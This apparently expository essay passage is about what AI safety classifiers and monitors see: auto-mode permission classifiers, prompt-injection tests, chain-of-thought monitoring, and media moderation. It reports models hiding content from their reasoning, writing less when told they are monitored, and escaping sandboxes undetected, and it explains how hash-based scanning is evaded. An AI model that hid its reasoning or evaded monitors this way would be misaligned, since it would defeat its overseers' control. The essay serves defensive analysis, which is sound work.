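A separate check, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to distrust the text and return to the user's request. The probe cannot approve actions, so an attacker who gets past it avoids only the warning. The agent's next risky command still has to pass a classifier that was never shown the attack.

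Stripping doesn't remove everything an interested party wrote, because the agent also writes the tool calls. Those have to stay, since they are the behaviour being judged.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports prompt injection tests that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with its own automatic reviewer turned on, and 19.03% succeeded with full access and no reviewer.

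The zero is a good result, but auto mode contributed little to it. With no permission checks, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two times in 2,160 if each of the three models faced the same 720 attempts. The testers had also optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Willison welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, Rehberger, an outside researcher, published an attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack succeeded in three of five trials, and variants succeeded in three and four of five. Those samples are tiny, and the attack was not among the 72 scenarios, so both results can be correct. The commissioned test shows that the models resisted one set of attacks, not that they resist attacks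 in general.

### When agents delegate work

Claude Code's main agent can give parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. This is a problem for a judge that trusts only the user's messages, because inside the subagent's session the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. So an action the main agent chose on its own would appear to have the user's permission.

Anthropic deals with this by running the classifier before the main agent hands over the work, when the classifier can still compare the instruction with what the user asked for and refuse the handover. In the laptop example, the main agent might tell a subagent to "upload the customer file to the reporting server". A classifier reading only the subagent's session would find a clear request to upload the file, while one reading the main session would find that the developer had asked for a tidier export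 program.

The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, because the subagent may have read something hostile while working. This time it reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but doesn't discard them. It can't undo an action that has already taken effect, so the individual checks during the subagent's work still matter.

### The missing history of a job number

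The clearest drawback of stripping tool results is that the classifier may lack the evidence to determine where a detail came from. Suppose a user writes "cancel my stuck job". The agent gets a list of jobs from the company's computing cluster, then issues a command to cancel job abc123. In one session, the list contained a single stuck job, abc123, which belonged to the user. In another, the list didn't identify which job to cancel, and the agent made up the ID.

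In both sessions, the classifier receives the same request, the same query and the same cancel command. The total variation distance between the two records is 0, so no judge can tell the sessions apart from them. The withheld tool result would have distinguished them.

Suppose 1,000 users make requests like this, and the agent picks the wrong job for 30 of them. A classifier that passes every cancellation lets through all 30 mistakes, some of which may destroy a colleague's work. Blocking every cancellation would prevent those mistakes but also stop 970 correct cancellations.

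Anthropic accepts the loss of this evidence to get better protection against prompt injection, and its rules favour blocking. In a case from its incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job and the agent chose the one with the most similar name. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else. The agent can then ask the user which job to cancel, and the answer reaches the classifier as a user message. One question is a small burden, but if users have to answer 970 questions to prevent 30 mistakes, they might go back to saying yes without reading. Auto mode was supposed to make that habit harmless.

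As a middle course, the harness could check whether "abc123" appeared in the job list and who owned it, then send the classifier only those two facts. This would reveal whether the agent had invented the ID, without exposing the classifier to the full text of the result. It wouldn't prove that "abc123" was the job the user meant.

### Context that Anthropic restored

By August 2026, Anthropic had given the classifier more facts of this kind. It can now check whether code is being uploaded somewhere public, private or on the user's list of trusted places. The command can look much the same whether a company's code is going to its own private repository (the shared store for a project's files), which is routine, or to a public one, which may be a leak.

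The classifier also receives the repository's git status before a command that might discard changes the developer hasn't yet saved to the project's history. The status lists those changes. A reset command could destroy a day's work if there are any, but is harmless if there are none. In both cases, the missing evidence was a fact about the agent's surroundings that software could look up without relying on the agent's account.

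Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the effect in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and showed Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding the new context and rules about where confidential data could go. Apollo repeated the test with other attacks, which Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

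Because the attacks were held out, this is fairly good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied. But Anthropic changed the rules and the context together. It also didn't report whether false alarms rose, and a classifier that had simply become stricter would miss fewer attacks too. The 7% can't be compared with the 17% from March, because the March figure comes from real overeager actions and the 7% comes from deliberately malicious attacks.

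Anthropic also created a group of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. This is aimed at the main weakness from March, since the classifier doesn't have to judge whether the user gave permission for these actions.

### Comparison with human approval

Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

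| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester and the classifier working together would have missed 110 commands, only six fewer than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse with repetition, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The testers could follow the whole session, so they probably had more evidence than the classifier. Their misses are an extreme case of a judge not using the evidence it had.

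The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also gave no false-alarm rates for the study, and a tester who rejected every command would have scored 100%. Even so, carelessness alone doesn't convincingly explain such a large difference. Outside the study, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that people do review Claude's work when there is something substantial to consider.

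Anthropic found a similar but smaller difference in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

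All of these figures, including those from outside tests, come from the company that sells the product and commissioned the tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation, which used tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorized. Among 253 actions that changed something, auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of those it should have blocked, mainly because the agent could often do the damage by editing files, and auto mode allowed those edits without sending them to the classifier. This was largely a gap in coverage, which changing what the classifier reads would not have closed. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic's later changes.

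Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A careful reviewer would judge better than the average tester in the study, but the study gives little reason to think many reviewers stay careful for long.

### Why OpenAI's monitor reads everything

OpenAI uses almost the opposite design to monitor the coding agents its staff use. A version built on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since retired, received everything the agent had read and done, including its tool results and chain of thought. OpenAI ran several monitors over each session, some of them older models, which offers some protection if one model is too lenient towards agents of its own kind.

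*UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the monitor missed 23% of attacks in some of AISI's tests, even though it read the agent's full transcript, including its reasoning. AISI found that the monitor's miss rate depended heavily on how testers generated the attacks.

The two companies' designs conflict less than they appear to, because the judges check for different things. Auto mode's classifier checks whether the user authorized an action, and the agent's motives hardly matter to that decision. OpenAI's monitor looks for misaligned behaviour, such as an agent trying to get around a restriction, and the agent's intention may appear only in its reasoning. The consequences of being misled also differ. If an explanation misleads auto mode's classifier into approving an action, the action happens at once. OpenAI's monitor reviews sessions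 afterwards, so a second monitor or a person may still catch the error.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured the value of reasoning in the study that *Monitoring Monitorability* describes. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three types:

- They changed something about a task, for example by adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the agent's behaviour.
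- They gave the agent a problem with only a few possible solutions and tested whether the monitor could tell which steps the agent had used.
- They tested whether the monitor could predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent had cheated on a coding task.

Reading the chain of thought gave the monitor a substantial advantage in almost every setting. For one agent, OpenAI's o4-mini, the researchers compared showing the monitor only the reasoning, only the actions and answer, or all of the agent's messages. More thinking time improved the monitor's results faster when it could see the reasoning, since the actions and answer alone contained less for it to find.

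These results partly reflect the questions asked. If a hint leads an agent to a different answer, the answer alone can't show whether the agent used the hint or solved the problem independently, but the agent may state this directly in its reasoning. These results don't show that auto mode's classifier would do better with the agent's reasoning, and Anthropic's comparison suggests it would do worse. But that comparison doesn't justify hiding the reasoning from a monitor that looks for cheating.

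OpenAI's study also gives a reason to treat an agent's reasoning differently from its messages to users. After an agent had finished, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the agent's new reasoning than when they could read only its reply. OpenAI's explanation is that training doesn't punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, so the model has little reason to present itself well there. A designer worried about persuasion might therefore remove the agent's messages but keep its reasoning. Anthropic removes both, and *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* found that reasoning can also mislead small monitors.

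Anthropic treats the two kinds of check as complementary. A classifier that reads only actions can stop an agent that disguises its purpose in its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look harmless. This works only if the evidence is still present in either the actions or the reasoning.

### Weaker evidence in both reasoning and actions

In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches models to reason, had not noticeably made them harder to monitor at the scale it was then using. But by September 2026, safety researchers were saying that GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) then linked better basic training to a greater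 ability to solve problems without written reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. These measures are indirect, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

Taylor and colleagues at AISI reached a similar conclusion from tests of models before release, and found some of the changes happening faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working, which would leave a monitor no reasoning to read. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

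Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

If reasoning becomes less informative, withholding it from a judge does less harm. But AISI's tests suggest that actions are becoming less revealing too. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, AISI told models to escape while a monitor read only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI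 tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. An even newer model, which AISI didn't name, reached 32% on the same measure.

These figures can't be used directly as a miss rate for auto mode, because its classifier also receives the user's messages and mainly judges agents that are trying to help. They are a reason not to assume that a judge can always rely on actions without seeing the reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. In the sandbox tests, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

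## Content cut, resized or transcribed before it is classified

Anthropic chose what to withhold from auto mode's classifier and gave its reasons. Evidence also disappears because of settings that nobody thinks of as safety decisions, such as how many words a classifier accepts, how strongly an app compresses photos, or how many frames a program takes from a video. The judge then examines something different from what a person sees or a model reads, which is a failure of binding even though the substitution is unintended.

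### Classifiers with short input windows

Many text safety classifiers are small models that accept only a few hundred words at a time. Meta's *Prompt Guard*, which screens for prompt injections and attempts to make a model break its rules, accepts at most 512 tokens, or somewhat less than 400 English words. The assistant it protects may process documents a hundred times as long.

The simplest way to make a long text fit a classifier's input limit is to truncate it, usually by keeping the beginning and dropping the rest. Suppose an assistant reads 2,000-token web pages in full, but a classifier checks only the first 512 tokens. If a harmful instruction is equally likely to be anywhere on the page, the classifier doesn't receive it in about 74% of cases. Even a classifier that made no mistakes on the text it received would have a balanced accuracy of only about 63%.

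Content is often cut before it is classified. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared detectors of prompt injections, running each one as its documentation describes. Most had 512-token windows, and most truncated anything longer. One detector's documented method cut the whole prompt at 512 tokens, which on long inputs removed the marker that opens the model's answer. The researchers instead shortened only the text being checked, to keep the marker.

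*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer texts, the classifier scores the start and the end, which together cover roughly twice that length. A 10,000-token answer would still have nearly 6,000 unchecked tokens in the middle.

Detectors can miss an attack even when the text isn't truncated. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that prompt injection detectors missed instructions embedded in documents, the longest of which was 206 tokens. The detectors had a 512-token window, so they had received the instructions, and a larger window would not have helped.

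### Splitting a long text into segments

Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning all of them. Every word then reaches the classifier, but a segment boundary may split the harmful passage. With 512-token segments, this happens to a 50-token passage about one time in ten.

If segments overlap, a passage cut off at the end of one can appear whole in the next. One of the detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* has a window of 1,024 tokens and moves it forward 768 tokens at a time. Neighbouring segments share 256 tokens, so any passage up to that length appears whole in at least one segment. The detector processes about a third more tokens than it would without the overlap.

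Splitting can help even when the whole text fits in the window. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It surrounded short safe and unsafe texts from 17 existing test sets with harmless Wikipedia passages. Across 15 models and settings, the average share of unsafe texts caught fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 words. When copies of the unsafe text filled the space instead, the share fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text.

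They then split each text into separate segments and flagged the whole text if the model flagged any segment. The table gives the average F1 score for six of the models. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of flags that were correct.

| Length of text | Whole text | 128-word segments | 512-word segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 82.7% | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| 2,048 words | 66.7% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
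| 32,768 words | 40.2% | 77.4% | 77.5% |

Splitting slightly worsened results on the shortest texts and recovered most of the loss on the longest. However, more than half the texts in this test were unsafe. Violations are rare in ordinary traffic, so false alarms would matter much more there, and they add up across segments just as they do across an agent's steps.

A stricter threshold for longer documents can remove many of these false alarms if the detector still separates harmful documents from clean ones. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) divided 2,000-word documents into 402 windows each and still scored the harmful ones higher than the clean ones 99.8% of the time.

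Other detectors separate the two groups less well. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on long papers, résumés, code reviews and emails. It found that larger segments led to more misses and fewer false alarms, and that no detector achieved a good balance between the two.

When harm depends on two distant passages, neither a better threshold nor more overlap between segments helps. Suppose a chatbot writes a long answer about a toddler with a fever. It mentions early on that the child weighs 12 kilograms, then recommends an adult dose a thousand words later. Each segment is harmless by itself. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of guardrails for language models, notes that checks on a complete text can catch harm that comes from how its parts interact, and checks on a complete conversation can catch attempts that unfold gradually.

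A company can combine the two kinds of check. The full method that Chen and colleagues propose first runs the guard model on the whole text and keeps any "unsafe" verdict, so it still catches whatever the model can detect by reading everything. It checks segments only if the whole text passes. But in a very long text, dilution weakens the whole-text check more than the segment check, so a harmful combination of distant passages can still get past both.

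### Compression and altered faces

Sharing a photo or video usually compresses it, which shrinks the file by discarding detail people are unlikely to notice. That detail may include the best evidence that somebody has altered a face.

JPEG, a common photo format, loses detail through rounding. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to a fine chequerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Because people barely notice fine patterns, JPEG uses larger steps for them.

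Suppose face-swapping software leaves a fine pattern with a strength of 20 along the edge of a cheek. JPEG divides that strength by a step size and rounds the result, so a step of 20 stores the pattern as 1, while a step of 99 stores it as 0 and no later software can recover it. The viewer still sees the same false face, because compression preserves the shapes and colours that form it.

Deepfakes are images or videos that software has altered or generated, often to imitate a real person. *LOGER* (2026) describes how strong compression suppresses the fine traces that deepfake detectors use, and how reducing the resolution distorts the local texture. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) adds that most detectors themselves crop the face and resize it to a fixed size before analysing it. A detector given a large original may therefore judge only a small square cut from it.

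FaceForensics++, an influential 2019 collection of manipulated face videos, included an uncompressed version and two compressed ones, and detectors of the time did worst on the most heavily compressed videos. But platforms use their own compression settings. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) reports that detectors trained under controlled conditions often fail on videos from social networks, and attributes this to the aggressive compression applied by services such as YouTube and Facebook.

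Current detectors vary widely in how well they cope. *TwinD* (2026) tested six of them on 19 sets of faces, changing one thing at a time:

- JPEG compression at five quality settings, from 80 down to 10
- five strengths of blur
- five strengths of random noise
- shrinking the face to 112 or 64 pixels across

The paper's detector, also called TwinD, had the highest average AUROC in every condition. Its training included compression and blur but no noise or shrinking, so training on the same kinds of damage can't explain its whole lead. That lead doesn't show that the damage was harmless, though. In a similar test, *R²BD* (2026) found that detectors generally got worse as the damage increased, although its own method was almost unaffected by JPEG compression. The least robust detector worked from an image in which most pixel values were close to zero, so even slight changes could obscure the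 evidence.

Resizing can change which detector is best. *CUPID* (2026) compared two detectors that look for fakes of a particular person. On one set of 1920 by 1080 videos, the older detector did better at full size, but the newer one overtook it once the videos were shrunk below 30% of their original width and height. At 20%, which the researchers consider realistic for social media, a frame measures 384 by 216 pixels and has 4% as many pixels as the original. A company that chose its detector using full-size videos could therefore choose the wrong one for smaller ones.

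The usual remedy is to train detectors on damaged images. *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026) applied up to 15 kinds of damage to each training image, including up to five rounds of compression and resizing to imitate repeated saving and reposting. *Bridging the Gap* estimated a platform's settings from a small set of uploaded videos, then applied those settings to other videos. Detectors trained on these imitations did about as well as detectors trained on videos actually uploaded to the platform.

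Training on degraded images can teach a detector to rely on traces that survive, but it can't recover a pattern that JPEG has rounded to zero. *LOGER* cites research showing that such training doesn't fully make up for the damage, even with very large datasets.

### Video sampled at intervals

A ten-minute video at 24 frames per second contains 14,400 frames. To save computing power, a moderation system may analyse only one frame every ten seconds, or 60 in all. If sampling starts at a random moment, the system has a 1 − 2/10, or 80%, chance of missing a two-second event entirely. More generally, the system misses an event of *d* seconds with probability 1 − *d*/*T* when the sampled frames are *T* seconds apart and *d* is shorter than *T*.

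To guarantee at least one frame from a two-second event, the system would have to sample every two seconds, taking 300 frames instead of 60. Even then, a single frame might show a raised hand but not whether it was about to strike or wave.

In *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), most of them at ByteDance, measured how often frame sampling misses events. In real videos of crime and violence, sampling one frame every ten seconds caught 60.6% of the events that annotators had marked. The researchers also inserted images lasting 0.1 to 0.2 seconds into 8,000 videos, imitating flashes they had found in material on TikTok. Sampling one frame every two seconds caught 11.8% of these images.

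Their alternative divides the video into shots and takes two frames from each, one typical and one as unusual as possible. With the same number of frames, it caught 84.7% of the brief flashes. For the real events, the improvement was much smaller, from 60.6% to 63.8%. The method works best when something looks very different from the surrounding footage, which may not be true of a real assault.

A judge may also still return a verdict when the relevant frames are missing. In *KFS-Bench* (2025), a video model that received none of the frames relevant to a question still answered correctly 53.8% of the time, compared with 73.2% when all its frames were relevant. Context and lucky guesses can produce a plausible verdict on an event missing from the model's input.

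Giving models more frames helps, but they still make many errors. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 questions about brief events, such as an object falling or a button flashing on a screen. In a sample of these videos, 88% of the decisive events lasted a second or less. The best model, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, while people answered 84.3% of a smaller sample correctly. The scoring was strict, since a model got credit for a multiple-choice question only if it chose the right answer however the options were ordered.

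Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, then fell slightly at eight and 16. To check whether missing frames explained the remaining errors, Liu and colleagues had people examine the frames that two open-weight models received at eight per second. The frames contained enough evidence for at least 278 of 300 questions, but the models scored only between 21% and 32% on those questions. Most of the shortfall for these two models was therefore utilisation loss, though newer models may do better.

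Choosing frames by their relevance to the question didn't reliably help either. With 64 frames per video, one such method concentrated on some events at the expense of others and covered 567 of 609 decisive events, compared with 582 for evenly spaced frames.

Some systems also cut the video before sampling it. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) gave its models key frames and a transcript from the first 60 seconds of each video, along with the title and thumbnail. The human reviewers also covered only the first 60 seconds, so the comparison was fair, but the results can't show how well either would moderate the rest of a longer video.

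### Speech judged from a transcript

Many voice systems turn speech into text and then moderate the text. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) describes this as the standard design in production. Transcription takes about 200 milliseconds and the text check another 50 to 100, a noticeable delay in a live conversation. In noisy conditions, the transcription software typically gets 8% to 12% of words wrong, and the text check runs on a transcript containing those errors.

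Even a perfect transcript leaves out most of what a listener hears:

- **Tone** can turn "nice house you have" into a threat, or a violent phrase into an obvious joke.
- **The speaker's identity** matters when an adult tells a child to keep a secret. A transcript that doesn't separate the voices may not even show that two people are talking.
- **Background sound** can include screaming or breaking glass that nobody mentions.

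Transcripts can cause false alarms as well as misses. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, a TikTok study by Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), gives examples of both and reports the largest direct comparison of transcripts with audio. The researchers tested moderation on about 45,500 samples for sexual violations and 117,400 for violent ones, taken from video and live streams in over 100 languages. At least three people labelled each sample. One version of the system received a transcript and two others received the audio, all with the same accompanying information.

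The scores below are PR-AUC, which averages the share of flags that are correct over different catch rates. Random guessing would score about 0.12 for sexual content and 0.08 for violence.

| Input and training | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Audio, with the underlying vision and language model unchanged | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Audio, with the whole model retrained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

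The improvement for sexual content is fairly convincing because the margins of error for the first and last rows don't overlap. For violence they overlap heavily, so the small gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from retraining the whole model. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison doesn't separate the value of tone and background sound from the effects of transcription errors or of better training on TikTok's rules.

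Another of their results is a reason not to simply buy better transcription software. They trained two versions of the audio model with the same budget but different mixtures of tasks. The version that concentrated on transcription had an error rate of 20.3% on a multilingual test, compared with 29.9% for the other. But it scored lower on moderation, with 0.459 instead of 0.565 on sexual content and 0.517 instead of 0.580 on violence.

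Giving a model the audio doesn't guarantee that it will use the tone. In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected 32,561 English clips, 6,728 of them toxic only because of how they sounded. On the test portion, NetEase's commercial moderation service flagged almost nothing, so it was about as accurate as a coin toss at separating toxic clips from safe ones. GPT-4o Audio reached 64.5% accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4%. When asked whether the toxicity came from the words or the sound, GPT-4o Audio almost never correctly identified the sound as the source.

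These results probably exaggerate the failures of real moderation. The researchers counted sarcasm and horror as toxic, and few platforms would want to block either. They also used synthetic voices to generate over a third of the clips. Their classifier reached 86.3%, but they had trained it on clips from the same collection. On an older collection with labels based on the words alone, its balanced accuracy was 72.3%, only three points above GPT-4o Audio's.

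Practice is starting to change. TikTok now uses Ye and colleagues' model, which takes in sound directly, for moderation in more than 100 regions.

### Which copy the judge should receive

A natural rule would be to give the judge exactly what the protected person or system receives. If an assistant reads all 2,000 tokens of a web page, the classifier should too, and if listeners hear a voice, the judge should hear it rather than read a transcript. Applying this rule exposes gaps that a company could miss if it only asked whether every item had been checked.

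Software that screens job applicants often reads text extracted from a résumé, while a recruiter looks at the page, so the software can receive hidden text that the recruiter does not see. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examined 62,029 résumés by comparing their extracted text with images of the pages. It flagged 602, about 1%, for possible hidden instructions. A judge that received only the page images would have protected the recruiter but not the screening model, which reads the extracted text. With long documents, the method could miss hidden text or report differences that did not exist.

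The rule sometimes means giving the judge a worse copy. Suppose a customer tells a voice assistant to transfer 100 dollars, and the assistant's transcription software writes 1,000. If the judge makes its own, correct transcript, it will approve a transfer of 100, but the assistant will send 1,000. The judge needs the same faulty transcript to assess what the assistant is about to do, and the audio to check whether the customer asked for it.

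For some questions, the recipient's copy is worse evidence than the uploaded file. Compressing a video can remove the fine traces that reveal a false face, so the platform should run the detector on the uploaded file before compressing it. That file may not be the original, since the uploader could have saved the video from another site, but it is the best copy the platform has.

The choice of copy therefore depends on what the judge has to decide. The delivered copy is best for judging what a person will see or a model will read. The earliest copy is usually better for judging where something came from or whether somebody altered it. If a platform can keep only one, it should normally keep the original and a record of the exact processing settings, because a judge can recreate the delivered copy from these but cannot recover the original from the delivered copy.

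If a platform checks an earlier copy, the content can change before it is delivered. The verdict on an upload applies to compressed versions only if the platform made them from that file and recorded that it did. If the user later trims the video or replaces its soundtrack, the platform has to check it again, even if the title and web address stay the same. Someone might also swap the file deliberately, which requires stronger protection than record-keeping.

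A classifier can avoid this gap by reading each token as the model produces it, so that it checks the same text the user receives. *HaloGuard 2.0* does this in about 24 milliseconds per token while monitoring 64 answers at once, and adds a delay only if it is slower than the model. But if the app displays each word immediately, the parent of the feverish toddler may read the wrong dose before the classifier flags it.

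## Checks on the device and their resistance to tampering

A platform that keeps the file it checked can ensure it delivers the same one. It loses that control when the check runs on a phone or laptop that someone else operates. The argument for checking at the source assumed that nobody interferes with the judge there. That assumption is usually safe with a user who turned the check on for protection, but not with a criminal who shares illegal images, an AI agent that can edit files on its own machine, or an outside attacker trying to get into other people's phones.

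Much of the research on this problem concerns child sexual abuse material in private messages. Several large companies search for it on their servers, and some governments want the search to continue after the servers can no longer read the messages.

### Scanning on a server and on a phone

A service that looks for known illegal images on its own server works in six steps, as Abelson, Anderson and colleagues explained in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021):

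1. The service chooses a program that turns an image into a short fingerprint, called a hash. It gives the program to a curator, usually a child-protection organization with legal permission to hold the images.
2. The curator returns a list of the images' hashes.
3. A user sends a photo through the server.
4. The server calculates the photo's hash and compares it with the list. A person may then review a match.
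5. Depending on local law, the service reports confirmed matches to the authorities.
6. The curator updates the list from time to time.

In client-side scanning, the service installs the list on every user's phone through ordinary software updates, and the phone compares each photo before encrypting it. A match may go to a server for a second check and then to a human reviewer. In other versions the phone only warns the user.

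End-to-end encryption is the reason for moving the check. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the devices in the conversation can unscramble it. The server can't read the data it delivers, so step 4 becomes impossible. The scrambled photo still contains the evidence, because a judge with unlimited computing power could break the encryption. But a real judge can get practically nothing from it, so encryption is an extreme case of a record that contains plenty of information, almost none of it usable.

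The server may still have metadata, such as who contacted whom and when. A new account that contacts many children and is mostly rejected may belong to someone grooming them (gaining their trust in order to abuse them), but it may also belong to a spammer. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) argues that metadata alone rarely gives the police enough to justify a search or an arrest. Levy was then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was a technical director at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, but they wrote that the paper didn't represent government policy.

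### Perceptual hashing and its two errors

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash should stay the same or nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. A simple one shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. Two pictures match if their 64-digit results differ in, say, five places or fewer.

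The method misses a known image if somebody has altered the copy so much that the hashes no longer match, and it raises a false alarm if an innocent photo happens to match a hash on the list. Allowing more differences between the hashes reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Accidental false alarms can be very rare. Abelson and colleagues show two pairs of different pictures, with each pair sharing a hash under NeuralHash, Apple's hash function. The pictures came from a collection of 14 million, which contains about 98 trillion pairs. If those were the only two collisions, a service that compared a billion photos a day with a list of a million hashes would get about 20 accidental matches a day. Real phones contain many near-identical photos, so the true figure could be quite different, but human reviewers could handle even a hundred times as many.

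Errors that people cause deliberately are much harder to prevent. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid 99.9% of the images they tried from perceptual hashing by making nearly invisible changes. Loosening the match enough to catch the altered copies would have flagged far too many innocent images for people to review. People can also construct innocent pictures that match. Outsiders extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's phones and published it, and within 48 hours others had produced such pictures.

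Levy and Robinson accept that current perceptual hashes are vulnerable, but they knew of no real-world attack on one in more than a decade of widespread use. That record comes from hashes running on servers, where an attacker can't easily study the program or test pictures against it, so it is weaker evidence that hashes would resist attack if every phone had a copy of the program.

A service can divide the work in ways that expose less. Levy and Robinson describe several arrangements:

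| Who calculates the hash | Who compares it with the list | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The phone | The phone | The phone's owner can study the program and perhaps the list |
| The phone | A server | The server gets a hash of every photo |
| The phone and a server, using a joint calculation that hides each side's data from the other | The same pair | Ready for exact copies, but still too slow for perceptual hashes in 2022 |
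| Several servers, each holding an encrypted share of the photo | One server or several | Slower, and the servers must not pool their shares |

These designs protect the photo, the list or both. None of them can make a dishonest phone submit the right photo.

### Checking one photo and sending another

When a server can read messages, the user sends a photo once, and the server checks and delivers the same copy. Levy and Robinson point out that an app with end-to-end encryption has to submit a photo to the check and, separately, encrypt and send a photo. An honest app uses the same photo for both steps, but someone who has modified the app can submit a harmless photo to the check and send an illegal one.

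This is a deliberate failure of binding. The judge may have received a complete photo and classified it correctly, but its verdict applies to a different photo from the one sent. Because the message is encrypted, the server can't compare the two photos.

The server's only advantage is binding, meaning that its verdict is certain to apply to the file the recipient gets. If a user disguises a photo before sending it, the server checks and delivers the disguised file, and may still miss what it contains.

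### Users who want the protection

A modified app matters only if the person holding the phone wants to defeat the check. In some of the seven types of online child sexual abuse behaviour that Levy and Robinson identify, the phone belongs to someone who would benefit from the check. In grooming, an adult may persuade a child to send explicit pictures and then blackmail the child for more. Levy and Robinson propose that a language model on the child's phone look for signs of this in conversations, warn the child and offer to report the messages to a moderator. The child has no reason to install a modified app, and the adult can't change the software on the child's phone just by sending messages.

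For this use, the assumption that nobody will interfere with the check is reasonable. The phone also has the best available record because it can read the whole conversation. Nothing has to leave the phone unless the child decides to report. Levy and Robinson note that phones already run similar models to detect spam and fraud.

Apple's Communication Safety is a current example. It began as a nudity detector that Apple announced in 2021 to warn users under 18 who were about to send or receive a naked picture. The original version would also have told the parents of children under 13. A commenter quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) distinguished it from the scanning that European governments were discussing, because it protects children from nudity and isn't meant to catch adults who share illegal images.

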